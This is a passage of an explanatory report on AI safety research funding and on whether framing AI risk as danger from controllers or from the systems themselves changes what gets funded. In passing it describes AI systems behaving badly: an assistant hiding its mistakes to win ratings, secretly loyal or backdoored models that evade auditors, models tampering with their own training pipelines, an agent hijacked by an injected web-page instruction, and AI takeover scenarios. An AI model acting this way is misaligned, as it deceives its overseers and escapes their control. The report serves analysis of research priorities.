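# How the question of who controls AI affects which safety research gets funded

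## Who pays for AI safety research, and which records show it

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Governments, philanthropies and AI companies pay for it, and they disagree about where the harm would come from. Some worry mostly about the controller, meaning the state, company, group or person that directs a system, while others worry that the system itself might behave dangerously whoever directs it. To tell whether this disagreement changes which research gets funded, it is necessary to know first what the research consists of, who pays for it and how much can be established from budgets and grant records.

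### Interpretability, evaluations and control

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour, often by examining its internal workings. A language model is made of numbers adjusted by training, and no engineer decides what any one of them is for, so researchers have to look for structure afterwards. They might record a model's internal activity while it processes thousands of sentences, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether each sentence is true. If the probe works on new sentences, the model probably carries that information internally, even where its answers don't reflect it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* gives a simpler project as an example of an interpretability grant, working out which features of a résumé lead an automated ranking program to score it highly.

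Evaluations test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. To test ability, researchers set tasks with checkable answers, such as hard mathematics problems, and count the successes. To test tendencies, they put the model in a situation where it could cheat or deceive and see how often it does. A model may be able to do something that it almost never does, so a good result on one kind of test is weak evidence about the other. One large recipient of funding for evaluations is Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI over three years, though the money also supports work on data and on the economics of AI.

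Control research aims to keep AI systems within set limits even if they cannot be trusted. Much other safety work tries to make a model well behaved, and control research looks for ways to use the model without serious damage in case this fails. The name is misleading, because the field does not study who controls AI. The research organisation Redwood Research pioneered the field, and Coefficient Giving is supporting it with more than $70 million over two years.

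### The funders

Some government money comes from agencies that fund outside research. In the United States these include the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military. Governments also run institutes whose own staff test AI models. The US institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The UK institute, which also gives grants, changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025.

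Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropy that funds AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by the grantmaking platform Manifund, puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million. The next largest, Longview Philanthropy, advises other donors and moved about $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, gave $35 million.

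AI companies pay for safety research mainly by employing people to do it. They also make some outside grants and gifts in kind. For example, Manifund notes that in October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The OpenAI Foundation falls between company and philanthropy, since it is a nonprofit whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI.

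### How much they spend

There is no audited total for spending on AI safety research. A reasonable estimate for 2025 is about $1.1 billion worldwide, but its components are so uncertain that a true figure of $0.7 billion or $1.6 billion would not be very surprising.

| Funders, 2025 | Low | High | Share at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropies | $314 million | $566 million | about 40% |
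| AI companies, staff only | $250 million | $800 million | about 47% |
| Governments, unclassified | $100 million | $200 million | about 13% |

The philanthropic figures are the most reliable. The high figure is the sum of the 2025 column in Manifund's digest, which includes policy work and training as well as research and counts some dollars twice. The low figure is the same sum with Coefficient's $409 million replaced by $157 million, the amount that Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports for technical AI safety alone. Six months after that letter, the organisation gave its 2025 total as $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together. All of these numbers can be right, but comparing the narrow figure for one year with the broad figure for the next would suggest a funding boom that did not happen.

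*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a compilation of dated events and grants, lists government funding of $159 million for the UK institute, $74 million for the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from NSF and $19.7 million from Australia. This averages roughly $90 million a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2026. The high figure allows for ordinary science grants and defence work that the compilation omits.

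The estimate in the company row is close to guesswork. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough count for Bloomberg and concluded that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The range in the table assumes that the plane holds 250 to 400 people and that each costs $1 million to $2 million a year. It excludes the computers they use, which could add a great deal. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from January 2026, instead measures the safety share of company publications, but its author doubts that this reflects the safety share of the companies’ research.

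These ranges are too wide to tell whether companies or philanthropies paid more in 2025. Governments probably came third. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* shows government funding overtaking philanthropy around 2023, but that seems to reflect how its chart counts money more than how much each funder gave. The chart includes only itemised grants and leaves out donors' own totals. By that count, all funders together gave about $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026, which is less than Coefficient alone reports committing in 2025.

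The expected giving for 2026 in Manifund's digest adds up to about $1.85 billion, again with some double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of that and the OpenAI Foundation for $250 million. If those expectations hold, more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety in 2026 will depend on how Coefficient sees the danger. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

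### Following public money from request to award

American public money passes through several stages, and each leaves a different document. The budget request records what the executive asks Congress for. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), which covers October 2026 to September 2027, includes $655.23 million for AI. An older, often-repeated comparison from the Federation of American Scientists set about $20 million a year for programmes devoted to trustworthy AI against nearly $800 million for AI as a whole. The new request provides a current counterpart to the $800 million but not to the $20 million, because its overview gives a single sum for AI with no separate amount for safety.

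A president's budget request shows what the administration wants, but it is a poor guide to the funding Congress will provide. For fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed cutting NSF by more than half. Congress provided $8.75 billion, a cut of 3%, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). Congress gave more than the president had requested to all five agencies covered by the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*.

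A steady AI budget can hide shifts between fields. The National Science Foundation requested $655.23 million for AI in 2026, slightly more than the $635.65 million in its 2024 plan. But AI funding for its computer science directorate, the one most likely to fund interpretability, would fall by a sixth, from $342 million to $285 million. Over the same period, AI funding would rise from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from about $2 million to $24 million in geosciences. A footnote to the breakdown warns that the amounts may overlap with other topics.

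The enacted amount, which is what Congress grants, has the force of law but seldom specifies a research topic. Rutgers' *AI and Data Science Landscape* (2025) notes that the 2024 spending law set no funding level for AI at NSF and only encouraged attention to transparency, interpretability and explainability. Totals can also mislead, because Congress has lately put many earmarks (sums for projects of its own choosing) into NIST's budget, so many that AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026) normally leaves them out of its charts. A president may also refuse to spend some of the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* records that President Trump cancelled $234 million in 2025 that Congress had designated as emergency funding for NSF's major equipment and facilities.

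Obligations, the amounts an agency legally commits to spend, are the best official measure of what it has done, but they are reported in broad categories. The NSF tables from the White House (2026) list obligations by programme activity, with a single row for the biological sciences, for example. Obligations can also lag well behind appropriations. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reported in April that NSF's new awards were running behind even those of fiscal year 2025. NSF made 8,377 grants that year, down 21%, by the count of AIMBE (2026), a society of biomedical engineers. A fall in safety grants during such a period may have nothing to do with anyone's view of AI.

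The standard source for comparing agencies is an annual supplement to the president's budget. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) lists $3.3 billion in requested AI research across the government, nearly all of it for purposes other than safety. It was published in November 2024, and its latest figures for actual spending are for fiscal year 2023. Its main table includes some AI work under other headings, such as robotics, so it lists $400 million for AI at NSF in 2024, while NSF's own count is $636 million. The National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, take part in the committees behind the supplement but have no rows in that table. Classified safety research, if there is much of it, would be missing from every total given above.

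### Reading calls and award records

A programme call is a funder's published invitation for proposals, with its topics, eligibility rules and terms. Calls are the most direct record of how funders frame safety research, because funders explain in them which problems they want solved. Manifund lists a current one, AI Forge, in which DARPA and NSF offer US universities about $1.5 million per award for work on interpretability, control and related subjects. But a call does not establish that any money was awarded. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed three AI safety calls between May and August 2026 and had announced no winners from any of them by November. Announced amounts are also unreliable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million.

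Award records list what agencies funded, usually with a title, an abstract, a recipient and an amount. They rarely label safety research, so someone has to read them to identify it. The Federation of American Scientists did this for grants from NSF's computer science directorate from 2018 to 2022. A keyword search returned about 1,000 grants a year. The analysts drew 100 at random from each year's results, read the titles and abstracts, discarded those not about AI, and assigned the rest to research directions. Between 10% and 15% of the AI money went to trustworthy AI, which includes fairness and privacy as well as robustness and interpretability. Interpretability got about 2%, with no real growth over the five years.

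Applying the 2% share to the directorate's $342 million for AI in 2024 gives about $7 million a year. This is useful as a rough estimate but unreliable for detecting change. In a sample of 100 abstracts, many of them not about AI, 2% of the money might be one or two grants, and a single large award could double it. The analysts could also see only the aims that applicants chose to include in their abstracts. Counting by hand is still better than relying on compiled lists. For example, *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds only about $1 million in interpretability grants in total, probably because most are part of general science awards and grants to whole organisations. The method is hard to extend beyond NSF because reporting differs considerably between agencies, a limitation that CSET's *Spurring Science* stresses after examining 235,692 grants from 45 agencies.

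Philanthropic databases give less detail. A typical entry from Open Philanthropy lists a recipient, a focus area, an amount and a date. One, for example, lists $775,000 to a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The entry doesn't show which of the three kinds of research the grant funded. Large grants may take months to appear. In November 2026, Manifund found that Coefficient's database still lacked its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new alignment organisation, Resolution, which Coefficient had announced in July. Old entries can also change. The 2025 total for one of Coefficient's funds dropped from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants.

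Timing also distorts the totals, because a funder that commits $70 million over two years may record it all in the year of the decision. The recipient's budget then seems to rise sharply and fall again, while its staff carry on as before. Shared funding inflates the totals further. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one research group, so adding the group's announcement to its funders' lists would count the same dollars twice. The UK institute's Alignment Project combines different categories of funder. It pools more than £27 million from backers that include philanthropies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and there is no public figure for what each contributed.

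Manifund's *Trace* tries to gather all this into one searchable database. It listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding when *Announcing Trace* appeared in August 2026 and $3.5 billion by November. Some of that increase is new giving, and some is presumably older giving that had only just been found. Software assigns most of the topic labels, and where funders publish nothing, the compilers enter estimates and mark them as such. The database is good for finding individual grants, but a trend in interpretability or control funding drawn from its labels would need checking against the grants themselves.

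## Danger in the controller or danger in the system

Funders who invite proposals for safety research usually explain why they want it, and they can often choose between explanations. A project on finding hidden goals in language models could be justified as a way to protect an army from a foreign model that has been tampered with, or to protect everyone from a model whose own developers misunderstand it. Communication scholars call this choice framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, in which journalists picked out foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

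A frame can change a choice without changing any facts. Entman retells an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers described the programmes by the lives they would save, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programmes by the deaths that would follow, only 22% chose the certain option. The experiment is limited evidence about research budgets, because the subjects answered one hypothetical question, while programme managers can take months and consult people who disagree. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced the audience.

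### The two framings

A controller framing describes AI risk as depending on who directs the system. The danger comes from what a rival state, a criminal, a company or a small group would want to do with advanced AI if they had it. The remedy is to keep the system from them or to make sure that somebody better has it first. A minister who argues that AI will be safe if democracies lead is using a controller framing, even without naming an enemy.

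A system framing describes AI risk as coming from the system's own behaviour, whoever directs it. In this framing, an AI system does harmful things that nobody asked for because of how people build and train it. The remedy is to understand the system, test it, contain it or not build it.

The stated cause of danger best distinguishes the two framings, because both can lead to the same remedy. Entman notes that a text need not include all four elements of a frame. A programme call for better interpretability tools has neither framing if it mentions no danger.

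People with opposite framings may agree about almost everything else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into schools, two of which expect superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) to arrive soon and to be overwhelmingly powerful. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" think the first country or company to build it will be able to defeat all others. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" think humanity will lose control of it. The two schools disagree about whether a superintelligence's operators could control it, so a person might move from one framing to the other after changing their mind about that technical question, without changing their opinion of China or anyone else.

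### Three similar distinctions

Danger in the controller is closest to misuse, and danger in the system is closest to misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call an AI system aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned system does not, while misuse is harm that people do with a system that works as they intend. But the controller framing covers more than misuse. A government may fear a rival's lead in AI without expecting the rival to break any rules, and a government that wants the lead for itself does not regard its own plans as misuse. Misalignment also depends on whose goals are considered, because a model that shares only its owner's goals may be misaligned with everyone else.

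Security usually means protection from adversaries, and safety usually means protection from accidents and faults. Security work is often framed around who controls the AI, but some of it protects against the system itself. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), takes its central idea from information security, where confidentiality means keeping secrets and integrity means preventing unauthorised changes. Stealing a model breaches confidentiality and gives the model a new controller, while tampering with it breaches integrity and changes how it behaves. The tamperer may even be an AI system. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes scenarios in which AI systems interfere with their own training pipelines so that later models inherit their loyalties. Locking down those pipelines would be security work that protects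 against a badly behaved system.

Danger from a controller and danger from a system can each be near-term or long-term. A fraudster's deepfake is a present danger from a controller, and a chatbot that invents medical advice is a present danger from a system. Coups and AI takeovers are the respective dangers at a larger scale. The distinction between near-term and long-term risk bitterly divided the field for a time. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described some factions as alarmed by far-future dangers or by current chatbots and deepfakes, and others as motivated by business revenue or national security. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes talk of existential risk for drawing attention and resources away from people whom AI already harms.

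### A test with two questions

Two questions can usually show whether a danger lies in the controller or in the system. Would the danger remain if a trusted controller held the system? Would it remain if the original controller held the system, but the system did exactly what that controller wanted? A trusted controller here is well-intentioned and reasonably careful, but cannot find flaws that current methods would miss.

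| Danger remains with a trusted controller? | Danger remains with an obedient system? | Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The controller | Conspirators use an obedient model in a coup |
| Yes | No | The system | A model has learned the wrong goal |
| No | No | A bad controller and a faulty system together | A company knowingly sells a model that failed its safety tests |
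| Yes | Yes | Something else, or two separate dangers | Two well-meaning states misjudge each other's strength and go to war |

In the third row, an honest company would have withheld the model, and an obedient model would have done no harm, so fixing either would have been enough. A funder could therefore truthfully describe research on this danger as being about the controller or about the system, which makes relabelling (describing unchanged research in new words) easy.

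War by miscalculation could happen even if the people controlling AI meant well and the AI obeyed them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could disagree about which is stronger and both go to war expecting to win. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise list the AI race as a separate category of risk from malicious use. Reducing this kind of danger requires diplomacy and ways of verifying agreements, and better interpretability might contribute little. A danger that seems to remain both with a well-meaning controller and with an obedient system may also be two dangers bundled together, which are better tested separately.

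### Hard examples

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, has the model. Stolen weights are a danger from the controller, because the same file would be harmless in trusted hands and an obedient model would follow the thief's instructions. The model's previous good behaviour offers little protection. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that thieves are in effectively the same position as designers, able to retrain the model for their own purposes, and that a tiny amount of further training can undo a company's safeguards.

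When a model learns the wrong goal, the danger is in the system rather than the controller. Suppose a company trains an assistant to be helpful, but the assistant learns to seek high ratings and hides its mistakes to get them. There would be no problem if the assistant did what the company wanted. A more virtuous company would have the same trouble, because it could not see the assistant's goal either.

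A coup carried out with AI can involve both dangers. The conspirators succeed if the model obeys them, but they could not be sure that it would. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about small groups seizing power with AI, argues that conspirators would have to trust their AI systems with so much that a misaligned system could easily take power for itself. This is a good objection to treating the two dangers as rivals, since an attempted coup might bring about a takeover that neither the conspirators nor their opponents wanted.

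Some cases are harder because two parties have a claim to be the controller. Suppose a ministry uses a foreign model with a hidden backdoor, so the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. If the ministry is the controller, the danger is in the system, because the ministry is trustworthy and a model that did only what it wanted would be safe. But the danger is in the controller if that is the foreign state, because the model does exactly what that state wants. Both answers are right, so the ministry could buy from a supplier it trusts or inspect the model, whoever made it.

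An AI agent (a system that takes actions such as sending email) may be hijacked by text it reads. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to forward the user's files, and the agent might follow it. It is more useful to treat the user as the controller and conclude that the danger lies in the system, which should have ignored the instruction. One could instead call this a danger from the controller, since the attacker briefly directs the agent, but the user cannot arrange for every author on the internet to be trustworthy. Rendall and colleagues raise the same weakness in a case where the stakes could be far higher, in which states let AI systems take part in decisions about nuclear weapons.

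The last example is a model secretly loyal to its maker. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for machine learning researchers, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, might be an enemy state or an executive at an AI company. A model loyal to its maker disobeys the customer but works as the maker intended, so the danger comes from the maker's aims.

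Outsiders may be unable to tell which kind of danger they are seeing. In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 sometimes consulted the stated views of Elon Musk, the head of xAI, before answering politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was an unintended result of information the model had about its own origins. If that explanation is right, the danger was in the system, because a well-meaning company could have produced the same model by accident. The same answers would have pointed to a danger from the controller if somebody had planted the preference.

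### Why the framings favour different research

Making AI systems more obedient reduces the danger from the system but can increase the danger from the controller. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Companies use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness training teaches a model to refuse bad users, but a helpful model will assist anyone it has not learned to refuse, and people who control the training can remove the refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that the creators of constitutional AI, a related technique, acknowledged that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

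Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the conflict between aligning AI and preventing its misuse is real but not inevitable. Alignment comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable to carry out a conspirator's long plans. Developers could also align a system with everyone's interests. Or they could give it goals that stay fixed when its owner's wishes change, though such a system might also resist good changes. These approaches are possible in principle, but the paper concludes that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A partly aligned system could pose both dangers, by obeying well enough to carry out one catastrophic order while remaining liable to turn on its owner.

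For someone worried about the people who control AI, control research is a safer investment than obedience research, though it has a similar limit. A monitor that blocks dangerous actions will block them whether a criminal customer requests them or a misaligned model attempts them on its own. But whoever runs the monitor can switch it off, so control research offers much less protection from a government or chief executive than from a customer.

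Finding hidden loyalties serves both concerns, because an auditor who can discover that a model is secretly working for a foreign state may also be able to discover that it is secretly working for itself. The available evidence suggests that examining a model's answers is not enough. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that Lamerton and Roger trained small models to favour a principal under narrow conditions and then had auditors question them. Direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what to look for. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* describes an earlier exercise in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. The auditors who found it had access to the weights and training data, while the team that could only query the model failed. Both results favour interpretability research, or at least tests with much deeper access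 than outside evaluators usually get.

The two framings lead to different tools. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, partly because there are few people a model is likely to be loyal to. It counts about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 more if one includes technical insiders. An evaluator could test for loyalty to each of them. Models from different companies could also check each other's work, since one conspirator would be unlikely to corrupt all of them. Neither method would help much against misalignment if every company made the same technical mistake and the resulting goal did not involve any particular person. A funder worried about foreign sabotage might pay for a list of names and a set of scenarios, and get little that helps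 with a model pursuing a goal of its own.

A focus on who controls AI can still lead to funding for work that people worried about the system itself would want. For example, *AI Integrity* recommends new US defence research programmes on detecting subverted models and on AI control systems, and gives continued American leadership as one reason.

### The case for worrying about the controller

Advocates of the controller framing often begin with a race between states. In Amadori and colleagues' version, AI systems eventually do most AI research, so the leader's advantage grows too fast for anyone to catch up. The leader then uses its systems to invent weapons, such as missile defences that could defeat a nuclear deterrent. This gives it what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, and it can dictate terms to everyone else. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori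 and colleagues cite, considers it plausible that a lead of a few months would be decisive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that democracies stay ahead together, restrict their rivals' access to chips and offer AI's benefits to countries that join them.

If this is right, a perfectly safe AI system could still be a disaster in the wrong hands, and alignment research would not prevent it. But a decisive advantage is a lot to assume. An essay for the Lowy Institute argues that Chinese developers are close enough behind to follow an American breakthrough, so any monopoly would be short unless its effects were immediate. Even a superintelligence might also struggle to overcome some countermeasures, as the political scientist James Fearon has argued about attempts to neutralise nuclear forces.

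Another version of the argument does not depend on a foreign rival. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that if one group had sole control of an aligned system that was better than humans at every kind of intellectual work, it could use the system to dominate everyone else, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much power. This version seems stronger because it holds even if China turns out not to be racing, and it applies to one's own government and companies as much as to an enemy's. It also undermines the usual remedy, which is to make sure the right side wins.

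Another, more practical argument is that the threat of punishment can deter people but probably not misaligned models. An insider caught planting a hidden loyalty in a model can lose their job and face prosecution, which makes another attempt harder. Catching a misaligned model does not change the training process that produced it, so the next model may have the same fault.

### The case for worrying about the system

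The main argument that the danger lies in the system is that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to seek power, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. A system whose goal is to cure a disease, win a game or make money will do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. If it is also much more capable than humans, it might take control from them even though harming them isn't part of its goal.

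Critics reply that extreme power might not be worth seeking, since a system could often do better by pursuing its goal directly, as a specialist does, than by first taking over the world. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a vastly superior system might need little effort to take over, and that it could pursue power alongside its main task. They also doubt that safety should depend on this argument. If powerful aliens were on their way to Earth and nobody could predict their aims, most people would be alarmed even without a theory of alien motivation. The analogy is fair for a system whose goals are unknown, but less persuasive for one that developers have trained, tested and used for years, provided the tests were good.

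Experiments give some reason to doubt that developers will get the goals they train for. In work on emergent misalignment, researchers trained models further on examples of insecure computer code, and the models began to endorse violence and assert that AIs should enslave humans, though the examples had nothing explicitly to do with either. But *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* contrasts this result with two experiments in which deliberately trained loyalties stayed as narrow as the researchers intended. Training may therefore be precise enough for a saboteur to give a model a secret loyalty, even if other developers still get behavior they didn't intend.

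Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against the controller framing from its own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival would have a strong reason to attack before the owner gets it. A hurried project would also be more likely to lose control of its system, and a successful one would concentrate enough power to threaten the democracy it was meant to defend. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

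A simple model clarifies the disagreement. Let p be the chance that the operators of a superintelligence keep control of it, and b the chance that they abuse it if they do. If both failures are equally bad, the chance of disaster is (1 − p) + pb. Someone who thinks p is 90% and b is 50% gets a 55% chance of disaster, mostly from abuse by the operators. Someone who thinks p is 50% and b is 10% also gets 55%, but nearly all of it comes from losing control of the system. The first person should prefer lowering b by five points to raising p by five points, and the second should prefer the reverse.

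The model also illustrates the possible downside of a race. Suppose the first person supports racing because it would put better people in charge and reduce b from 50% to 30%. If haste lowers p from 90% to 70%, the chance of disaster falls slightly, to 51%. If haste lowers p to 60% instead, the chance rises to 58%. Nobody knows the true values, but an argument for racing based only on b is incomplete.

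### The race narrative and its critics

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of talking about one. A race, or talk of one, might encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation instead.

Later work focuses more on who benefits from the narrative. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats it as a political tool that weakens regulation at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies have used the narrative. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind China. In 2024, opponents of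 a California bill to require safety tests claimed it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for President Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from about $800 million to $1.8 billion, though the request covered AI in general and much else was happening in AI at the time.

An argument can be convenient for a company and still be correct, so it matters more whether China is racing. Transformer notes that China's main plan for AI does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore paths to general AI. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. This is good evidence against claims that Beijing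 already has a crash programme, but weaker evidence about what it would do if an American company seemed close to success.

That possibility is why some critics consider the narrative dangerous even where it is false. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) warns that the narrative could become self-fulfilling, as each government prepares for the race it expects the other to run. Rendall and colleagues add that the race may have no winner. The first state to gain superintelligence might dominate its rivals, but a system that escaped control might dominate every state, including the one that built it.

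The critics and the people they criticise sometimes share a funder. Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, and reports that Coefficient also funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race with China. A funder's framing may therefore be hard to infer from the opinions of the organisations it supports.

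## How a framing could change what gets funded

A government might talk constantly about a foreign rival and still pay for the same safety research as before. The claim that a framing changes which research gets funded therefore needs four premises:

1. Funders changed where their texts locate the danger.
2. Their spending changed afterwards.
3. The spending would have been different if the framing had stayed the same.
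4. The research itself changed, as well as the way people described it.

Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, should give the whole claim only 24%.

### Objections to the premises

Most funding documents mention several dangers, so a reader who expects a shift can usually find one by quoting selectively. A strategy might discuss both criminals and uncontrollable systems before and after the supposed change. This would be much less of a problem if someone compared the same kind of document from the same body in successive years and classified the passages without knowing their dates.

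A real change in the texts may still have no effect on spending. For fiscal year 2025, NIST requested an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. In *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto noted that the Senate's appropriations committee had backed NIST's budget request in full, while the House proposed $83.5 million less for the agency. In March 2025, Congress instead extended the previous year's funding. Anyone who looked only at the Senate committee's position might have credited a framing with an increase that did not happen. Answering this objection requires data on the amounts Congress enacted or agencies obligated.

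The hardest claim to establish is that the spending depended on the framing. A new administration may change an agency's vocabulary and its budget in the same month for unrelated reasons. A frightening demonstration of a model's abilities might also change both, regardless of what anyone thought of China. Or officials may choose a project first and then look for a justification that will please their superiors. The best evidence would be a comparison between two funders that faced the same events but framed them differently, or internal records showing that officials rejected a project until somebody offered a new reason for it.

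Researchers may carry on with the same work and describe it in whatever terms the funder likes. Abstracts are the easiest thing to rewrite, so finding out whether the work has changed requires comparing the experiments, the models tested and the methods used. The research an agency funds can also change while every group continues its existing work, for example if the agency drops a group that studies deceptive models and picks up one that studies planted backdoors.

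### Six channels

Suppose an agency spends $20 million a year looking for hidden goals in language models, and its officials start to describe the danger as foreign sabotage. The new framing could affect the programme in six ways.

| Channel | What might happen | What an observer could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Total amount | Congress provides $40 million instead of $20 million | The enacted amount grows faster than the agency's other AI funding |
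| Agency in charge | The programme moves from a science agency to a defence agency | The money disappears from one budget and appears in another |
| Who may apply | Foreign universities become ineligible | New eligibility rules and a different list of winners |
| Topics chosen | Awards go to work on planted triggers instead of goals that a model develops in training | Different experiments in the funded projects |
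| Required outputs | The agency wants a tool for screening foreign models instead of published papers | New deliverables in calls and contracts |
| Wording of proposals | Applicants replace "misaligned" with "compromised" and change nothing else | New abstracts with the same methods, staff and experiments |

A framing can raise total funding for safety research without favouring any particular kind. If the $20 million becomes $40 million and every project doubles in size, there is more research but the mix is the same. If only the wording changes, both the amount and the mix of research stay the same.

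The other channels affect which research people do, and they are likely to change together. A defence agency is probably more willing than a science agency to restrict who can apply, limit publication and ask for working tools. Someone who reports a new agency, new applicants and new outputs as three separate findings might therefore be counting one decision three times.

The outputs a grant requires may matter more than its topic. For example, a grant list could label two projects as interpretability when one pays a researcher to explain how a model represents its goals and the other requires a detector for planted triggers. The first researcher can publish a partial explanation as progress, while the second will prefer whatever catches the most triggers, even if nobody understands why it works.

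Suspicion of a rival state can also change who gets money without any formal rule about who may apply. The US Department of Justice's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, was part of a wider rise in tension that brought scrutiny to American scientists with Chinese collaborators. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors between 2009 and 2013. The comparison group was 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. After tensions rose, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal money a year, relative to the comparison group. They also moved further from their previous topics, judging by the journals they cited.

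The pandemic may explain part of this, since it could have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries. But the scientists' funding from all sources fell less, by 10.8%, which suggests a cause specific to federal money. That cause need not be discrimination by the agencies, since Li and colleagues cite survey evidence that senior scientists became less likely to apply for federal grants. Eligibility rules would not show this effect. Changing topic reduced the loss on average, but it did not help in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and electronics.

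### How much money it takes to change a scientist's direction

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, lets scientists propose their own subjects. It also issues targeted calls, with money set aside for subjects it has chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their usual work. Myers looked at who applied, which is better than looking at who published because it includes scientists who were willing to change direction but didn't win a grant.

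The first step was to measure how close each call was to each scientist's earlier publications. Myers used an algorithm that gives two documents a higher score when they share more topics, and counts rare topics more heavily. The second step was to model the decision to apply. In simplified form, the value to a scientist of entering a competition is

V = W(s, p, n) − C(s)

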